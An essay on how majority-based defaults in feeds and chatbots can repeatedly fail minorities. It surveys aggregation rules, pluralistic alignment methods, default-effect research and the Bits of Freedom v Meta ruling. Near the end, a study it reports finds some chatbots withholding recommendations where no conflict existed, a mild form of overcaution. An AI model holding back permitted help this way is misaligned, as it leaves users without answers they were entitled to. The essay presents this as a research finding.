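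The average user wins 14 votes in both cases, so a company that looked only at average satisfaction would see no difference. Each vote is also equally fair when examined separately. To find the problem, the company has to follow the same people across many decisions. Sign language users, for example, may be in the minority on the top ten videos, on captions and on the order of search results.

In *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy*, Abizadeh argues that majority rule meets formal conditions of equality but doesn't give members of lasting minorities equal power in practice. A person's power depends partly on how many others want the same thing. If two users have one vote each, but one nearly always has 69 allies and the other has 29, only the first can expect to get what they want by voting.

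In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023), Feffer, Heidari and Lipton tested mathematically whether averaging people's views is kinder to minorities than counting votes, since everyone affects an average. They studied a proposal based on Moral Machine, a website that asked people whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), Noothigattu and colleagues used 18,254,285 of these choices, made by 1,303,778 people. They estimated how much weight each person gave to features of the victims, such as age or being a passenger, and then averaged the weights into a single set for the car to use.

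Feffer and colleagues imagine two groups whose members all agree with one another. They represent each group's weights as an arrow. The wider the angle between the arrows, the more often the groups disagree about whom to spare, and at 90 degrees they disagree in half of all cases. The average of everyone's weights is a third arrow between the other two. The share of disputed cases that the minority wins is then

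(angle between the average and the majority) / (angle between the two groups)

For a minority of 30 percent, the formula gives these results:

| Angle between the groups | Share of all cases in dispute | Share of disputed cases the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 120° | 67% | 21% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% |

The minority always wins less than 30 percent of the disputed cases, and its share falls as the disagreement grows. When the two arrows point in nearly opposite directions, adding the minority's arrow mostly shortens the majority's without turning it much, and only the direction affects the car's choices. Still, the minority does better this way than it would if each case were decided by a separate majority vote, because it would lose every vote.

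The results are worse if people misstate their views to get their way. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can exaggerate in the other direction until the average matches its true view. Feffer and colleagues prove that if the groups reach a point where neither can gain by changing its report, the majority wins every disputed case. For a minority of 30 percent, such a point exists unless the groups disagree in more than about 86 percent of cases, in which case the reports never settle. The groups don't have to coordinate, as long as each person knows the groups' sizes and which way the average points.

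This model is deliberately simple. Real groups contain disagreement, the model assumes that dilemmas are spread evenly in every direction, and visitors to Moral Machine had little reason to misstate their views. The model therefore doesn't show how often minorities would lose in practice, but it shows that averaging everyone's views isn't enough to give a minority a proportional share of the decisions. Using the median of each weight instead of the average removes the incentive to exaggerate, but in this model the majority then wins every disputed case, even when everyone is honest.

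John Stuart Mill gave the classic warning about majorities in *On Liberty* (1859). He wrote that the will of the people in practice means the will of "the most numerous or the most active part of the people". That describes a play count well, since a few devoted fans can put a song on top. Mill thought the tyranny of the majority could work through custom and opinion as well as law, and that social pressure left people fewer ways to escape than law did.

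A popular feed forbids nothing, and a user who wants signed clips can search for them, so calling it tyranny would be an exaggeration. But Mill also held that a person who does something merely because it is the custom makes no choice, and much the same is true of someone who watches whatever the app shows first.

Protecting minorities can go too far as well. *When Should the Majority Rule?* accepts that modern democracy needs limits on majorities, but warns that special protection for powerful minorities can distort political competition. Similarly, a large record label may demand guaranteed places in a platform's top ten. The label is also a minority, but it can reach listeners in other ways, including paid advertising. Its case is much weaker than that of users who can't understand any of the videos on the list.

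### A checklist for a majority default

A team can test a proposed default with four questions before it relies on what most people chose.

| Question | How to find out | The majority's choice is easier to defend if | It is harder to defend if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the question factual or evaluative? | Ask what evidence would prove the default wrong | It is factual and people judge it well and independently, or it is evaluative and people must share one result | Popular errors are common, or people want different things and could each have them |
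| Are the stakes equal? | Ask what the worst-served users can't do under the default | Losing is a mild annoyance for everyone | A few people lose access, money or safety |
| Do the minorities shift? | Follow the same users across many decisions | People who lose one decision often win the next | The same people keep losing |
| Is the default cheap to change? | Watch people from the minority try to change it | They find the switch and get something as good | They can't find it, may not use it or have nothing to switch to |

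The team shouldn't combine the answers into a single score, because a good answer to one question may not make up for a bad answer to another. A default that 95 percent of users can change in two seconds is still a poor one if it harms the remaining 5 percent. When the default is a response to a factual question, the team should also check whether the same response is right for everyone, since the usual adult dose of a medicine can be dangerous for a child.

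Suppose a chatbot has to choose between Celsius and Fahrenheit for users in one country, and knows nothing else about them. Some visitors will get the wrong scale every time, but the majority's choice is easy to defend because the choice is a matter of habit, a wrong guess does little harm, and a user can correct it with one word. A top-ten list with no signed clips is much harder to defend, because it leaves the same people with nothing to watch each day. Changing the default doesn't help them if the app's only other list is also a popularity ranking.

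## What can be used instead of the most popular option

A sign language user who finds nothing to watch in the top ten needs a default based on more than view counts. A company could choose a single list by another standard, show several options, set different defaults in different places, ask people what they want, or collect data and personalize after all. These alternatives differ in cost and in how they fail, but the most important difference for a default is how well each serves someone the system knows nothing about.

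### Training for the worst-served group

The maximin rule can also guide the training of a language model. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applies it to groups instead of individuals. The method first sorts annotators by taste. It starts with several reward models, assigns each annotator to the one that best predicts their choices, retrains each reward model on its own annotators, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Each step of the language model's training then finds the group whose reward model gives the current answers the lowest score, and adjusts the language model to raise that score.

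Chakraborty and colleagues tested this on pairs of groups with different tastes, using GPT-4 to simulate the annotators. In one pair, with ten majority annotators for each minority annotator, a single reward model predicted the minority's choices correctly 42 percent of the time, worse than chance. A language model trained on a single reward at that ratio beat the original model in 55 percent of comparisons judged by the majority's taste and 45 percent of those judged by the minority's. With maximin training, the figures were 57.5 and 60 percent.

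That comparison favors the method, because the maximin model's annotators appear to have come from the two groups in equal numbers. An ordinary model trained on an even mix scored 56 and 52 percent. The test used only 50 prompts, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, studied what happens when the minority is small. In their test, the majority wanted positive film reviews and the minority wanted short ones. Maximin training came close to treating the groups equally only when the minority supplied about 20 percent of the data. It trains each group's reward model on that group's comparisons alone, so a group that supplies 5 percent of 10,000 comparisons gets a model trained on 500. Their method instead uses everyone's comparisons to learn which features make an answer good, and uses each group's own data only to estimate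 how much that group cares about each feature. This raised win rates by up to 20 percent.

Maximin training can also lower quality for everyone else. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, propose a compromise that gives every group some weight but gives more to groups that have scored poorly. If *h* is the running average of a group's scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, its weight is proportional to e^((1 − *h*)/0.1). Two groups with averages of 0.8 and 0.6 would get 12 and 88 percent of the weight. In tests on opinion surveys with three small language models, this method improved the worst group's score by up to 28 percent over plain averaging, and in most cases its overall scores were higher than those of maximin training. The scores measured how well a model matched another program's predictions of each group's survey answers, so they are only indirect evidence that people would be better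 served.

A stranger doesn't have to reveal anything to benefit from a model trained this way, because the groups are used only during training. The extra work falls to the company, which needs several reward models, and *MPO* (2025) notes that balancing their competing objectives also makes training unstable. The method doesn't protect groups that the company never identified.

### Approval from people who usually disagree

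Community Notes, a programme on X (formerly Twitter), looks for content that people on opposite sides both approve of. Volunteers write short notes that add context to a post, and other volunteers rate them. X publishes the code, and the core of the method has four steps:

1. The software turns each rating into a number: 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful".
2. It assumes that a rating is roughly *m* + *a* + *b* + *f* × *g*. Here *m* is the average of all ratings, *a* is how generous the rater is, *b* is how helpful the note is, and *f* and *g* are the positions of the rater and the note on a single scale.
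3. It finds the values that best fit the ratings, with a penalty for large values. The penalty is five times heavier on *a* and *b* than on *f* and *g*, so the software attributes approval to a shared position where it can, and credits the note only with what is left.
4. It shows the note to everyone if *b* is high enough. The published threshold is 0.40.

The software places raters who keep agreeing with each other at the same end of the scale, without anyone labeling them as left or right.

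The same formula could rank videos. Suppose 70 raters are at +1 on the scale and 30 are at −1. All 70 approve of a political clip and none of the 30 do, while 60 percent of each side approve of a cooking clip. By a simple count, the political clip wins by 70 approvals to 60. If we ignore the average, the raters' generosity and the penalties, the political clip must satisfy *b* + *g* = 1 and *b* − *g* = 0, so its *b* is 0.5. The cooking clip has a *b* of 0.6 and wins. In this simple case, *b* is the average of the two sides' approval rates, so the 30 raters have as much influence as the 70.

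An unknown viewer has a good chance of finding such content acceptable, whichever side they are on. But the method protects a minority only if that minority forms one end of the scale. Sign language users probably fall on both sides of a political divide, so this ranking could leave them no better off than a popularity ranking. The method is also slow, because it needs ratings from people who have already rated other things, and most proposed notes never reach the threshold. These drawbacks matter less for a note under a disputed post, which everyone reads, than for a feed of new videos.

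### A default chosen for shared experience

Public broadcasters such as the BBC have long tried to give a whole population some shared experiences. Ferraro, Ferreira and colleagues (2023), in *Commonality in Recommender Systems*, argue that recommenders for films, music and books should do the same, and that these experiences should be diverse. They want human editors to pick categories that deserve more attention, such as films by women or music from outside the West. They also want those editors to be accountable to a wider community that knows the field.

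Commonality is the probability that every user becomes familiar with a category. One user's familiarity is roughly the share of the category's items that they see, with less credit for items further down the list. Commonality is the product of all users' familiarity values. Suppose a category has ten films and there are two users, who look through their whole lists. If a shared list shows both users the same two films, commonality is 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. If a personalized system shows one user four of the films and the other none, the average familiarity is still 0.2, but commonality is 0.

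A list of hits also gives people a shared experience, but it would score zero on commonality if it contained nothing from the chosen categories. Ferraro and colleagues compared recommenders on films, music and books and found that commonality captured something existing measures of accuracy, diversity and fairness did not. They concluded that strengthening a shared culture may require recommendations that aren't personalized.

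A default list chosen by editors needs no data about the viewer, but it does need paid editors. Measuring what people see doesn't show whether they like it, so a list could score well while viewers abandon it. Editors also get more say than viewers, which popularity rankings seem to avoid. This is easier to justify for a public library than for an app that people open to relax. But editors could include signed films that a ranking by number of viewers would leave out.

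### A range of answers, or answers in proportion

Language models can also give more than one answer. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), by Taylor Sorensen and colleagues, describes three kinds of pluralistic model. An *Overton* pluralistic model presents the range of reasonable views in one reply (the name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas the public finds acceptable). A *steerable* model can adopt a particular perspective on request. A *distributional* model gives each answer as often as people in a given population do.

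Wu and Bodhwani illustrate the difference with a hypothetical question about whether a city should have more car-free streets. Suppose 50 percent of residents want many more, 30 percent want more with exemptions, and 20 percent want no change. An Overton reply describes all three positions. A distributional model argues for wide expansion in half of its conversations and for no change in a fifth. If a user asks a steerable model to put access for people with limited mobility first, it works out what follows from that priority. A steerable model still needs a default for when the user hasn't given it a priority.

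An Overton reply presents several views, so a stranger may find their own among them, but it takes longer to read. Wu and Bodhwani propose judging it by coverage, the share of people's views that the reply includes, and validity, the share of the reply's views that people hold. If people hold three views and a reply lists four, two of which are theirs, coverage is 67 percent and validity is 50 percent. Without validity, a model could raise its score by inventing positions. Giving each view equal space can also mislead readers about how many people hold it or about the evidence for it.

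Few studies have tested whether models can do this. Of the 29 works that met Wu and Bodhwani's strictest criteria in October 2026, only four dealt with covering a range of views. All four treated a population as a whole, and none checked whether the range included the views found within a particular country or social group.

Distributional answers give each view its share across many conversations, but a user who asks once sees only one view. A fifth of the people who asked about streets would hear only the case for no change, and might take it for the model's considered advice. For a medicine dose, answers that reflect people's disagreement would also repeat their mistakes. Distributional answers suit requests such as a metaphor about time better, because variety is welcome and an unusual reply harms nobody.

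Averages can hide missing views. In another of Wu and Bodhwani's examples, members of a group choose three answers 70, 20 and 10 percent of the time, and a model gives them 70, 30 and 0 percent of the time. The total variation distance is only 10 points, but the model never gives the answer that one person in ten chose.

### Lotteries and sets of reward models

The random ballot is a simple way to give answers in proportion to first choices. Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend a different random method for language models, the *maximal lottery*. A lottery here assigns each option a probability of being shown. Two lotteries are compared by drawing an option from each and asking a random user which they prefer. A maximal lottery wins at least half the time on average against any other lottery.

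If one option beats all the others head to head, a maximal lottery always picks it. Among the 100 users who ranked three video clips, that option was A, so everyone would see A every time. The lottery picks at random only when the majorities form a cycle. In the variant where A beats B by 51 to 49, B beats C by 62 to 38 and C beats A by 51 to 49, the maximal lottery shows A 86 percent of the time, and B and C 7 percent each. A's share is large because only C beats it, and C loses to B by so much that showing B occasionally is enough to cancel C's advantage. A random ballot would show A only 25 percent of the time.

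A maximal lottery respects majorities when they conflict, but it doesn't give minorities a share. Its strongest technical advantage is that, if each annotator makes one comparison, no method has a better worst-case guarantee for average benefit, which comparisons don't record. Halpern and colleagues explain that a training method called Nash learning from human feedback aims at this lottery by having versions of a model compete to write the answer people would prefer. Adding an exact copy of an answer doesn't affect the other answers' chances, but adding a near-copy can, however close it is.

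*Pairwise calibrated rewards*, which Halpern and colleagues also describe, preserve disagreement without sorting people into groups. The company trains a small set of reward models so that, for any two answers, the share of reward models that score one higher matches the share of annotators who prefer it. If 60 percent of annotators prefer an answer, three of five reward models should score it higher. Each reward model scores answers by a consistent set of preferences and can be used to train its own version of the language model. The company can then pick a version at random for each conversation, show answers from several, or let the user choose. The preferences of small groups can still be lost, since five equally weighted reward models can represent shares only in steps of 20 percent.

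A set of reward models can also vote on the answer. In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026), a language model writes several candidate answers, a "jury" of reward models that each represent one person ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. The company can inspect every ranking, and it can add a juror with little extra work by estimating how much the person it represents cares about a few fixed qualities. Freedman's test used six, including care, equality and respect for authority.

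The jurors in this test were simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, whose values Freedman specified by hand. Juries of 30 voted on answers to questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft under plurality, Borda, Copeland and instant runoff, which repeatedly drops the option with the fewest first choices and transfers its votes. Freedman drew each jury 200 times. When all the jurors came from one century, the four rules had the same most frequent winner in seven of nine cases. With a mixed jury, they agreed on one of the three questions. The table gives the mixed jury's most frequent winner, by its number on the list of answers, and how often it won.

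| Question | Plurality | Instant runoff | Borda | Copeland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | Answer 6 (55%) | Answer 6 (67%) | Answer 8 (66%) | Answer 8 (66%) |
| Marriage | Answer 4 (47%) | Answer 4 (41%) | Answer 6 (70%) | Answer 6 (80%) |
| Witchcraft | Answer 3 (63%) | Answer 3 (88%) | Answer 3 (93%) | Answer 3 (81%) |

On the first two questions, plurality and instant runoff selected the answer that the 16th-century jury preferred on its own, while Borda and Copeland, which also count lower rankings, selected the 20th-century jury's answer as a compromise. The 16th-century jurors agreed with one another much more than the others did, so they probably voted as a bloc while the rest split their first choices. With invented jurors and only three questions, the experiment can't show how often the rule would matter in practice. It does show that when users disagree, which is when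 a company needs a jury, the company can't leave the rule to its engineers as a detail.

### Separate defaults for countries and communities

A company usually knows even a new user's language and rough location, so it can set a default for each country or region. Suppose two countries have equal populations. In the first, 80 percent of people prefer X and 20 percent prefer Y, and in the second the shares are reversed. A single default for both countries satisfies half the users, while separate defaults satisfy 80 percent.

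Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, measured a gain of this kind using people's ratings of four coffees. Their method uses one comparison from each person to learn a different lottery for each combination of groups a person belongs to. They compared it with a single maximal lottery for everyone. For the worst-served group, the best fixed lottery would have provided 28 percent more benefit than the single maximal lottery, but only 8 percent more than their method.

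Gains like this depend on whether group membership predicts what people want. Brodkey and colleagues prove that when it doesn't, separate lotteries can't improve the worst-case guarantee. Small groups also require a larger overall sample. Reaching the same accuracy for a group that makes up 1 percent of users takes a sample about ten times as large as for one that makes up 10 percent. The system must also know which groups a person belongs to when it answers, and it may know little more about a stranger than their country.

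Separate defaults create new minorities. In the two-country example, 20 percent of people in each country still get the wrong default. If the single default had been Y, the change makes people in the first country who prefer Y worse off, even though half of the combined population shares their preference. Countries can differ even when people within each country disagree. Zhang and colleagues found that people's choices varied widely within each of five countries.

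A country label can also lead a language model to exaggerate differences between groups. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a demographic phrase in the prompt may trigger a stereotype, and suggest checking for this by including questions on which groups barely differ. If the model's answers to those questions differ sharply between groups, it is exaggerating. A company could safely use location to choose between Celsius and Fahrenheit, but a reply about marriage that assumes everyone in a country holds its most common view would be wrong for many people there. Recent immigrants and travellers may get a poor default on both questions.

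### Asking the user

In *Deciding by Default* (2013), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared three ways to handle a choice that many people face. An *impersonal default* is the same for everyone, a *personalized default* is based on what is known about each person, and *active choice* requires people to decide for themselves. He thought impersonal defaults work well when people want similar things, or when the subject is technical and unfamiliar. Personalized defaults suit a more varied population if the information about each person is accurate. Active choice is best when people differ and whoever would set the default knows too little about them or has interests of their own.

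A company that earns money from viewing time and knows nothing about a new user seems to fit that last description. But asking takes time, and people may answer badly if they don't understand the options. Suppose a question takes 5 seconds to answer, and finding and changing a setting takes 60. Asking everyone then saves time overall if the default would be wrong for more than 5/60 of users, or about 8 percent. The threshold is lower if a wrong default does more than waste time. Asking about captions or sign language is easily worth 5 seconds, even if few people need them.

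Asking users to choose is harder to justify when there are 40 questions in a row, because people start clicking whatever is first. The list of answers can also exclude some users. If an app asks new users which sports they like, those who want news can only skip the question, and the app still needs a default for them.

A chatbot can wait to ask the user a question until the answer matters. If someone asks for code that probes a system for security weaknesses, the model may need to know whether they have permission. In *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote 91 prompts in which values conflict, reasonable people disagree or important information is missing. They gave the prompts to four models and checked whether the replies recognized the problem and handled it suitably, for example by asking a question or laying out the disagreement. Only 13.7 percent of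 the 364 replies did so fully, and 27.2 percent did so at least in part.

Bao and colleagues built the prompts to expose this weakness, so the figures don't describe ordinary conversations. The researchers blame part of the problem on how companies test models. Tests that score a single reply may rate a question as less helpful than a confident answer, and training on those scores would teach a model to guess.

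### More personalization

It may seem better to have no common default. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that models trained on pooled preferences serve an average user who may not exist. The problem grows with the number of preferences. Suppose 60 percent of users prefer an informal tone, 60 percent short replies and 60 percent plain words, and these preferences are unrelated. A model that follows all three majorities fully suits only about 22 percent of users (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6).

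Gârbacea argues that personalization would help people with minority tastes without making anyone else worse off, and cites gains of 15 to 30 percent on LaMP, a set of personalized writing and prediction tasks. The claim is convincing for tone and length, because my neighbour loses nothing if a chatbot writes shorter replies to me.

The main objections concern privacy, flattery and isolation, and Gârbacea takes all of them seriously. A system can infer someone's politics or health from preferences that look harmless. A system that learns what pleases a person may keep confirming what they already believe, or steer them towards what suits the company. If everyone gets different information, people may lose the common ground they need for public debate. Gârbacea replies that shared models carry a similar risk, and cites a finding that heavy use of language models led to nearly 70 percent more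 essays staying neutral on a contested question.

The proposed solution is to personalize within limits. Style, length and difficulty can vary, while factual accuracy and safety stay the same for everyone. Contested topics need safeguards, such as exposure to other views, and users should be able to inspect and delete what the system has learned about them. These limits are hard to draw. Gârbacea would let emphasis vary along with style and tone, but an AI college adviser that learned to put less emphasis on money could leave a poor student unaware of the Pell Grant.

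Personalization also has little to offer a newcomer, and Gârbacea lists new users among the engineering problems that remain. A common way to estimate what someone will like is to combine their own record with everyone else's:

estimate = (*n* × the person's own average + *k* × the population's average) / (*n* + *k*)

Here *n* is the number of choices the system has seen from this person, and *k* sets how quickly the system starts to rely on them. If *k* is 10, two choices give the person's own record 17 percent of the weight, and ten give it half. With no choices, the estimate is the population's average, which is the popular default again. *n* stays at zero for someone who opts out, or for a teenager whom the law protects from personalization.

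### Comparing the alternatives

A company can combine several alternatives to the most popular option. An app might ask users whether they want captions, choose units of measurement based on location, and fill a few places in a shared list with editors' choices.

| Alternative | Value it serves | Typical failure | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin training | Protecting the worst-served group | Small or unidentified groups lose out, and overall quality may fall | Advice that could seriously harm one group |
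| Approval across opposed groups | Agreement across a divide | It misses minorities that don't form a side, and it is slow | Notes on disputed posts |
| Shared cultural experience | Common exposure to neglected work | Editors choose what few people enjoy | Public broadcasters and libraries |
| A range of answers | Letting people judge for themselves | Replies get long, invent views or suggest false balance | Contested moral and political questions |
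| Answers in proportion, including by calibrated rewards | A fair share for each view over time | One person gets a rare or mistaken answer | Creative requests, repeated visits to a feed |
| Maximal lottery | Respecting majorities that conflict | Minorities get nothing when one option beats all others | Choices with no clear majority winner |
| Jury of reward models | A vote that outsiders can check | The result depends on the jurors and the rule | Decisions the company may have to explain |
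| Regional default | Fit with local habits | It ignores local minorities or relies on stereotypes | Units, language, local services |
| Asking | The user's own judgment | People tire, skip the question or misunderstand it | A few settings with high stakes, such as captions |
| Personalization | Fit with the individual | It can invade privacy, flatter and isolate, and it can't help strangers | Style and difficulty, for users who agree to it |

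## Deciding who sets the default and how users can change it

After comparing these alternatives, a company must pick one or let someone else choose. When two people ask a chatbot for a joint recommendation, the model often makes that choice for them, possibly without either noticing. In *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, the independent researcher Yuxuan Du measured how often this happens.

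### When nobody has said who chooses the rule

Du gave three language models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus) two people's ratings of the same five options and asked each model to pick one option for both people to share. In one case, the ratings were as follows.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person asking | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| The other person | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
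| Sum of the ratings | 4 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Lower of the two ratings | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

Option C gives one person something they rate 9 and the other something they rate 1, while option D gives both something they rate 4. C has the highest total, so it wins if the ratings are added up. Under maximin, the winner is D because its minimum rating is the highest.

The study used 2,000 sets of ratings. Half were random whole numbers from 0 to 10, and half came from MovieLens, a site where people rate films. In 1,200 of the sets, the two rules led to different options. Each model was given every set under three versions of the request, for a total of 18,000 responses. One version only asked for a recommendation. In another, the user told the model not to decide how to trade off the two people's preferences, and to check first if reasonable approaches could lead to different choices. The last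 version let the model choose a reasonable approach and asked for a brief explanation.

When the request didn't mention who should choose the rule, GPT gave a single recommendation in 93.3 percent of the conflict cases, Qwen in 96.1 percent and Claude in 97.9 percent. When the user kept the decision, the models gave a single recommendation in only one of 3,600 responses. In almost all the others, they showed which approach led to which option and asked the user to choose. When the user handed the decision over, the models always gave a recommendation.

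The recommendations matched different rules depending on the model and the source of the ratings. The table shows how often they matched the rule that adds up ratings. Nearly all the rest matched maximin.

| Model | Random ratings, nobody assigned the choice | Random ratings, model told to choose | Film ratings, nobody assigned the choice | Film ratings, model told to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
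| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 79.2% | 55.6% | 58.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.9% | 52.8% | 26.9% | 40.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 59.2% | 81.0% | 60.9% | 86.0% |

In the case above, when told to choose, GPT and Qwen recommended C and Claude recommended D. The models found the right option in all 1,500 trials in which Du told them which rule to use, so the differences did not come from poor arithmetic. The models also had no fixed rules of their own. When Du repeated an identical request, GPT changed its recommendation 8 percent of the time, Qwen 10 percent and Claude 20 percent. GPT and Qwen changed their recommendations more often when the same numbers described restaurants or trips.

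The models almost always asked when the user had told them to, which shows that they can recognize the conflict and explain it. It is striking, then, that they so rarely did so unprompted. Most people who want help choosing a restaurant won't think to add an instruction about aggregation rules.

A model told to check first may also hold back when it doesn't need to. When both people had the same favourite, Qwen still held back 17 percent of the time under this instruction, while GPT always gave a recommendation and Claude nearly always did. When the favourites differed but both rules picked the same option, GPT gave a recommendation in only 1 percent of cases and Claude in 65 percent. Some of that caution may be justified, since a third rule might have picked something else.

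A more serious problem is that only the person typing gets to choose the rule. In the example, that person rates D at 4 and C at 1, so they can pick maximin because it gives them the better result. The other person rates D at 4 and C at 9 but has no say. Letting "the user" decide settles who has authority only if there is one user or everyone affected can answer.

The study covered only single exchanges between a model and one user about two people and five options, with preferences already expressed as numbers. The MovieLens users had rated films for themselves rather than to choose one with a stranger, and the comparison assumes that three stars means the same thing to both people. A language model classified the replies, though people who checked 270 of them agreed with it at least 98.5 percent of the time on the main measures. Newer versions of the models may behave differently.

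### Whether users can simply change it

Defaults that users can change are certainly better than fixed ones. A company might argue that it therefore matters little who sets them, but that depends on whether people who would prefer something else usually switch, which researchers have tested many times.

Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, combined 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. Each dataset compared choices where an option was preselected with choices where people had to select it themselves. Preselecting an option raised its uptake by an average of 0.68 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). In the 38 datasets with a yes-or-no choice, the average increase was about 27 percentage points. If that average applied to TikTok's 134 million European users, changing the preselected feed would change which feed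 about 36 million of them see.

The results varied widely around the average. Of the 58 results, 46 were clearly positive, ten were too uncertain to show an effect and two were clearly negative. Effects tended to be larger for consumer decisions and smaller for environmental ones. They were also larger when people took the default as a recommendation or as the existing state of affairs. A feed labeled "Popular" may have a larger effect because people take it as a recommendation, since it seems to have the approval of both the company and the crowd.

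Researchers worry that studies with dull results go unpublished, which would make the average too high. Jachimowicz and colleagues looked for signs of this and found, if anything, that studies with large effects were missing. Correcting for the apparent gap raised the average from 0.68 to 0.80. The results varied so much that the team advised caution about these tests, so the correction is weak evidence that the true effect is larger.

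Later work found smaller and less consistent effects. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) reports four experiments, one with a nationally representative sample, and a combined analysis that added four pilot experiments. Preselecting the option the researchers wanted people to choose gave it a bigger advantage when people had little time. The paper describes the advantage as trivial or nonexistent when they had longer. This suggests that defaults matter less for a decision people stop to think about, such as a pension, than for a notice that appears while someone is waiting for a video to load. A platform could reduce the effect of its default by asking when users have more time.

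*The Limits of Defaults* describes an older experiment on organ donation that shows why a low switching rate doesn't prove that people are satisfied. When the default was donating, 82 percent of participants chose to donate, compared with 42 percent when the default was not donating. A third group had to choose with nothing preselected, and 79 percent chose to donate. So nearly half the people who would have agreed to donate if asked directly seem to have stayed with the default of not donating.

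A company could use the same design to test a feed by randomly splitting new users into three groups. The first group would get the popular list by default, the second would get a list of followed accounts by default, and the third would have to choose. If 80 percent of the first group keep the popular list but only 45 percent of the third group pick it, the company can't use the 80 percent as evidence that people want it. The test can't show which feed is better for users, since people may choose badly even when they have to choose.

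### Bits of Freedom v Meta

Switching is harder still if the app undoes the user's choice. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, made this its main complaint against Facebook and Instagram. Article 38 of the Digital Services Act requires a feed option without profiling, and both apps offered one in date order. But the option was hard to find in parts of the apps, and users who chose it were back in the personalized feed the next time they opened the app.

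In April 2025, the Dutch group Bits of Freedom and other European groups complained to the Irish regulator, which supervises Meta's European business. Bits of Freedom also asked Meta directly to respect users' choices, and sued when talks failed. It used a procedure for urgent cases because the Netherlands was due to hold parliamentary elections on 29 October.

The District Court of Amsterdam ruled against Meta on 2 October 2025. Golunova (2025), in *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users' right*, explains that the court relied partly on Article 27 of the Act, which requires platforms to make such settings directly and easily accessible. The court also found that resetting the choice was a *dark pattern*, a design that manipulates users or interferes with their ability to decide freely. Article 25 forbids such designs. The court said that making people choose repeatedly leads to "choice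 fatigue" and infringes their autonomy. It gave Meta two weeks to make each Dutch user's choice permanent and the option easier to find. Meta would owe €100,000 for each day it failed to comply, up to €5 million.

Meta argued that any measures should end after the election, and also that it would need six to twelve months to make the changes. Fabbri, in *Ineffective by design*, takes this as a sign that the company didn't intend to comply. Lawyers often make inconsistent arguments in case one fails, so Fabbri may be reading too much into this. Still, if the court had accepted both arguments, its order would have expired before it had any effect. Meta introduced the changes on 6 January 2026, just over three months after the ruling.

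This was too late for the election. On 28 October, the day before the vote, the appeal court had suspended the order until the end of the year. Even after the launch, about 4 percent of users had to wait until mid-March because of technical problems.

By the appeal hearing in January, Meta had withdrawn its objections to the finding that it had broken the law, though it said it would contest the finding in separate proceedings. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) therefore ruled mainly on whether the case was urgent and how large the penalties should be. On 10 March it upheld the order and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. At €100,000 a day, the new maximum would take 100 days to reach, up from 50. Bits of Freedom had asked for a maximum of €100 million, which would have taken 1,000 days.

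Bits of Freedom didn't win on every point. It argued that a small downward arrow next to "For You" didn't make it clear enough to Instagram users that they could switch feeds. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed because the arrow is a common symbol for a menu. The group also complained that the feed without profiling lacked useful functions, but neither court ruled on this because the group hadn't asked for an order about it. A platform might therefore satisfy the order with an option that lasts but is less pleasant to use.

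According to EDRi's *Court again rules in favour of Bits of Freedom* (2026), which Bits of Freedom wrote, most Dutch users can now choose between Meta's personalized feed and a chronological feed of accounts they follow. The court order doesn't cover other countries. In May 2026, Bits of Freedom announced that Meta had appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which checks whether lower courts applied the law correctly and doesn't reassess the facts. The case was still pending when Fabbri described it that summer. A ruling for Bits of Freedom could influence how other European countries apply the Act, while a ruling for Meta might let it bring back the old design.

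Individual users had very little part in this. A campaign group and a few judges changed the apps for a whole country, and Meta argued that the decision belonged to the European Commission instead. The Commission has yet to issue detailed guidance on how such controls should work. In August 2025 it invited bids for research that would include how often people use them. Fabbri ends by asking whether users will use the control they have gained. Low use alone wouldn't show that they prefer the personalized feed.

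### Who writes a chatbot's defaults

Chatbots have no switch between personalized and popular answers, but some companies publish documents describing how their models should behave. Under OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a model should by default answer factual questions from reliable evidence. On moral questions such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally explain the relevant laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a side. But it should say clearly that fundamental violations of human rights, such as slavery, are wrong.

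When reasonable people hold several views, the model should give each one attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". Level of acceptance is a measure of popularity. Suppose 70 percent of people in one country accept one view, 20 percent a second and 10 percent a third. If acceptance alone determined the split, a 300-word reply would give the three views 210, 60 and 30 words. But if most people in the world hold the third view, a global count would give that view the most words. The rule doesn't specify whose acceptance counts, or what to do when a widely accepted view has little evidence behind it.

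OpenAI also includes example answers, which follow a different pattern. The answers on taxing the wealthy and on whether to adopt a dog or buy from a breeder each give two sides about equal space, without mentioning how many people agree with each side. Equal space may well be better for these questions, but a reader who wants to know the default has to reconcile the rule with the examples.

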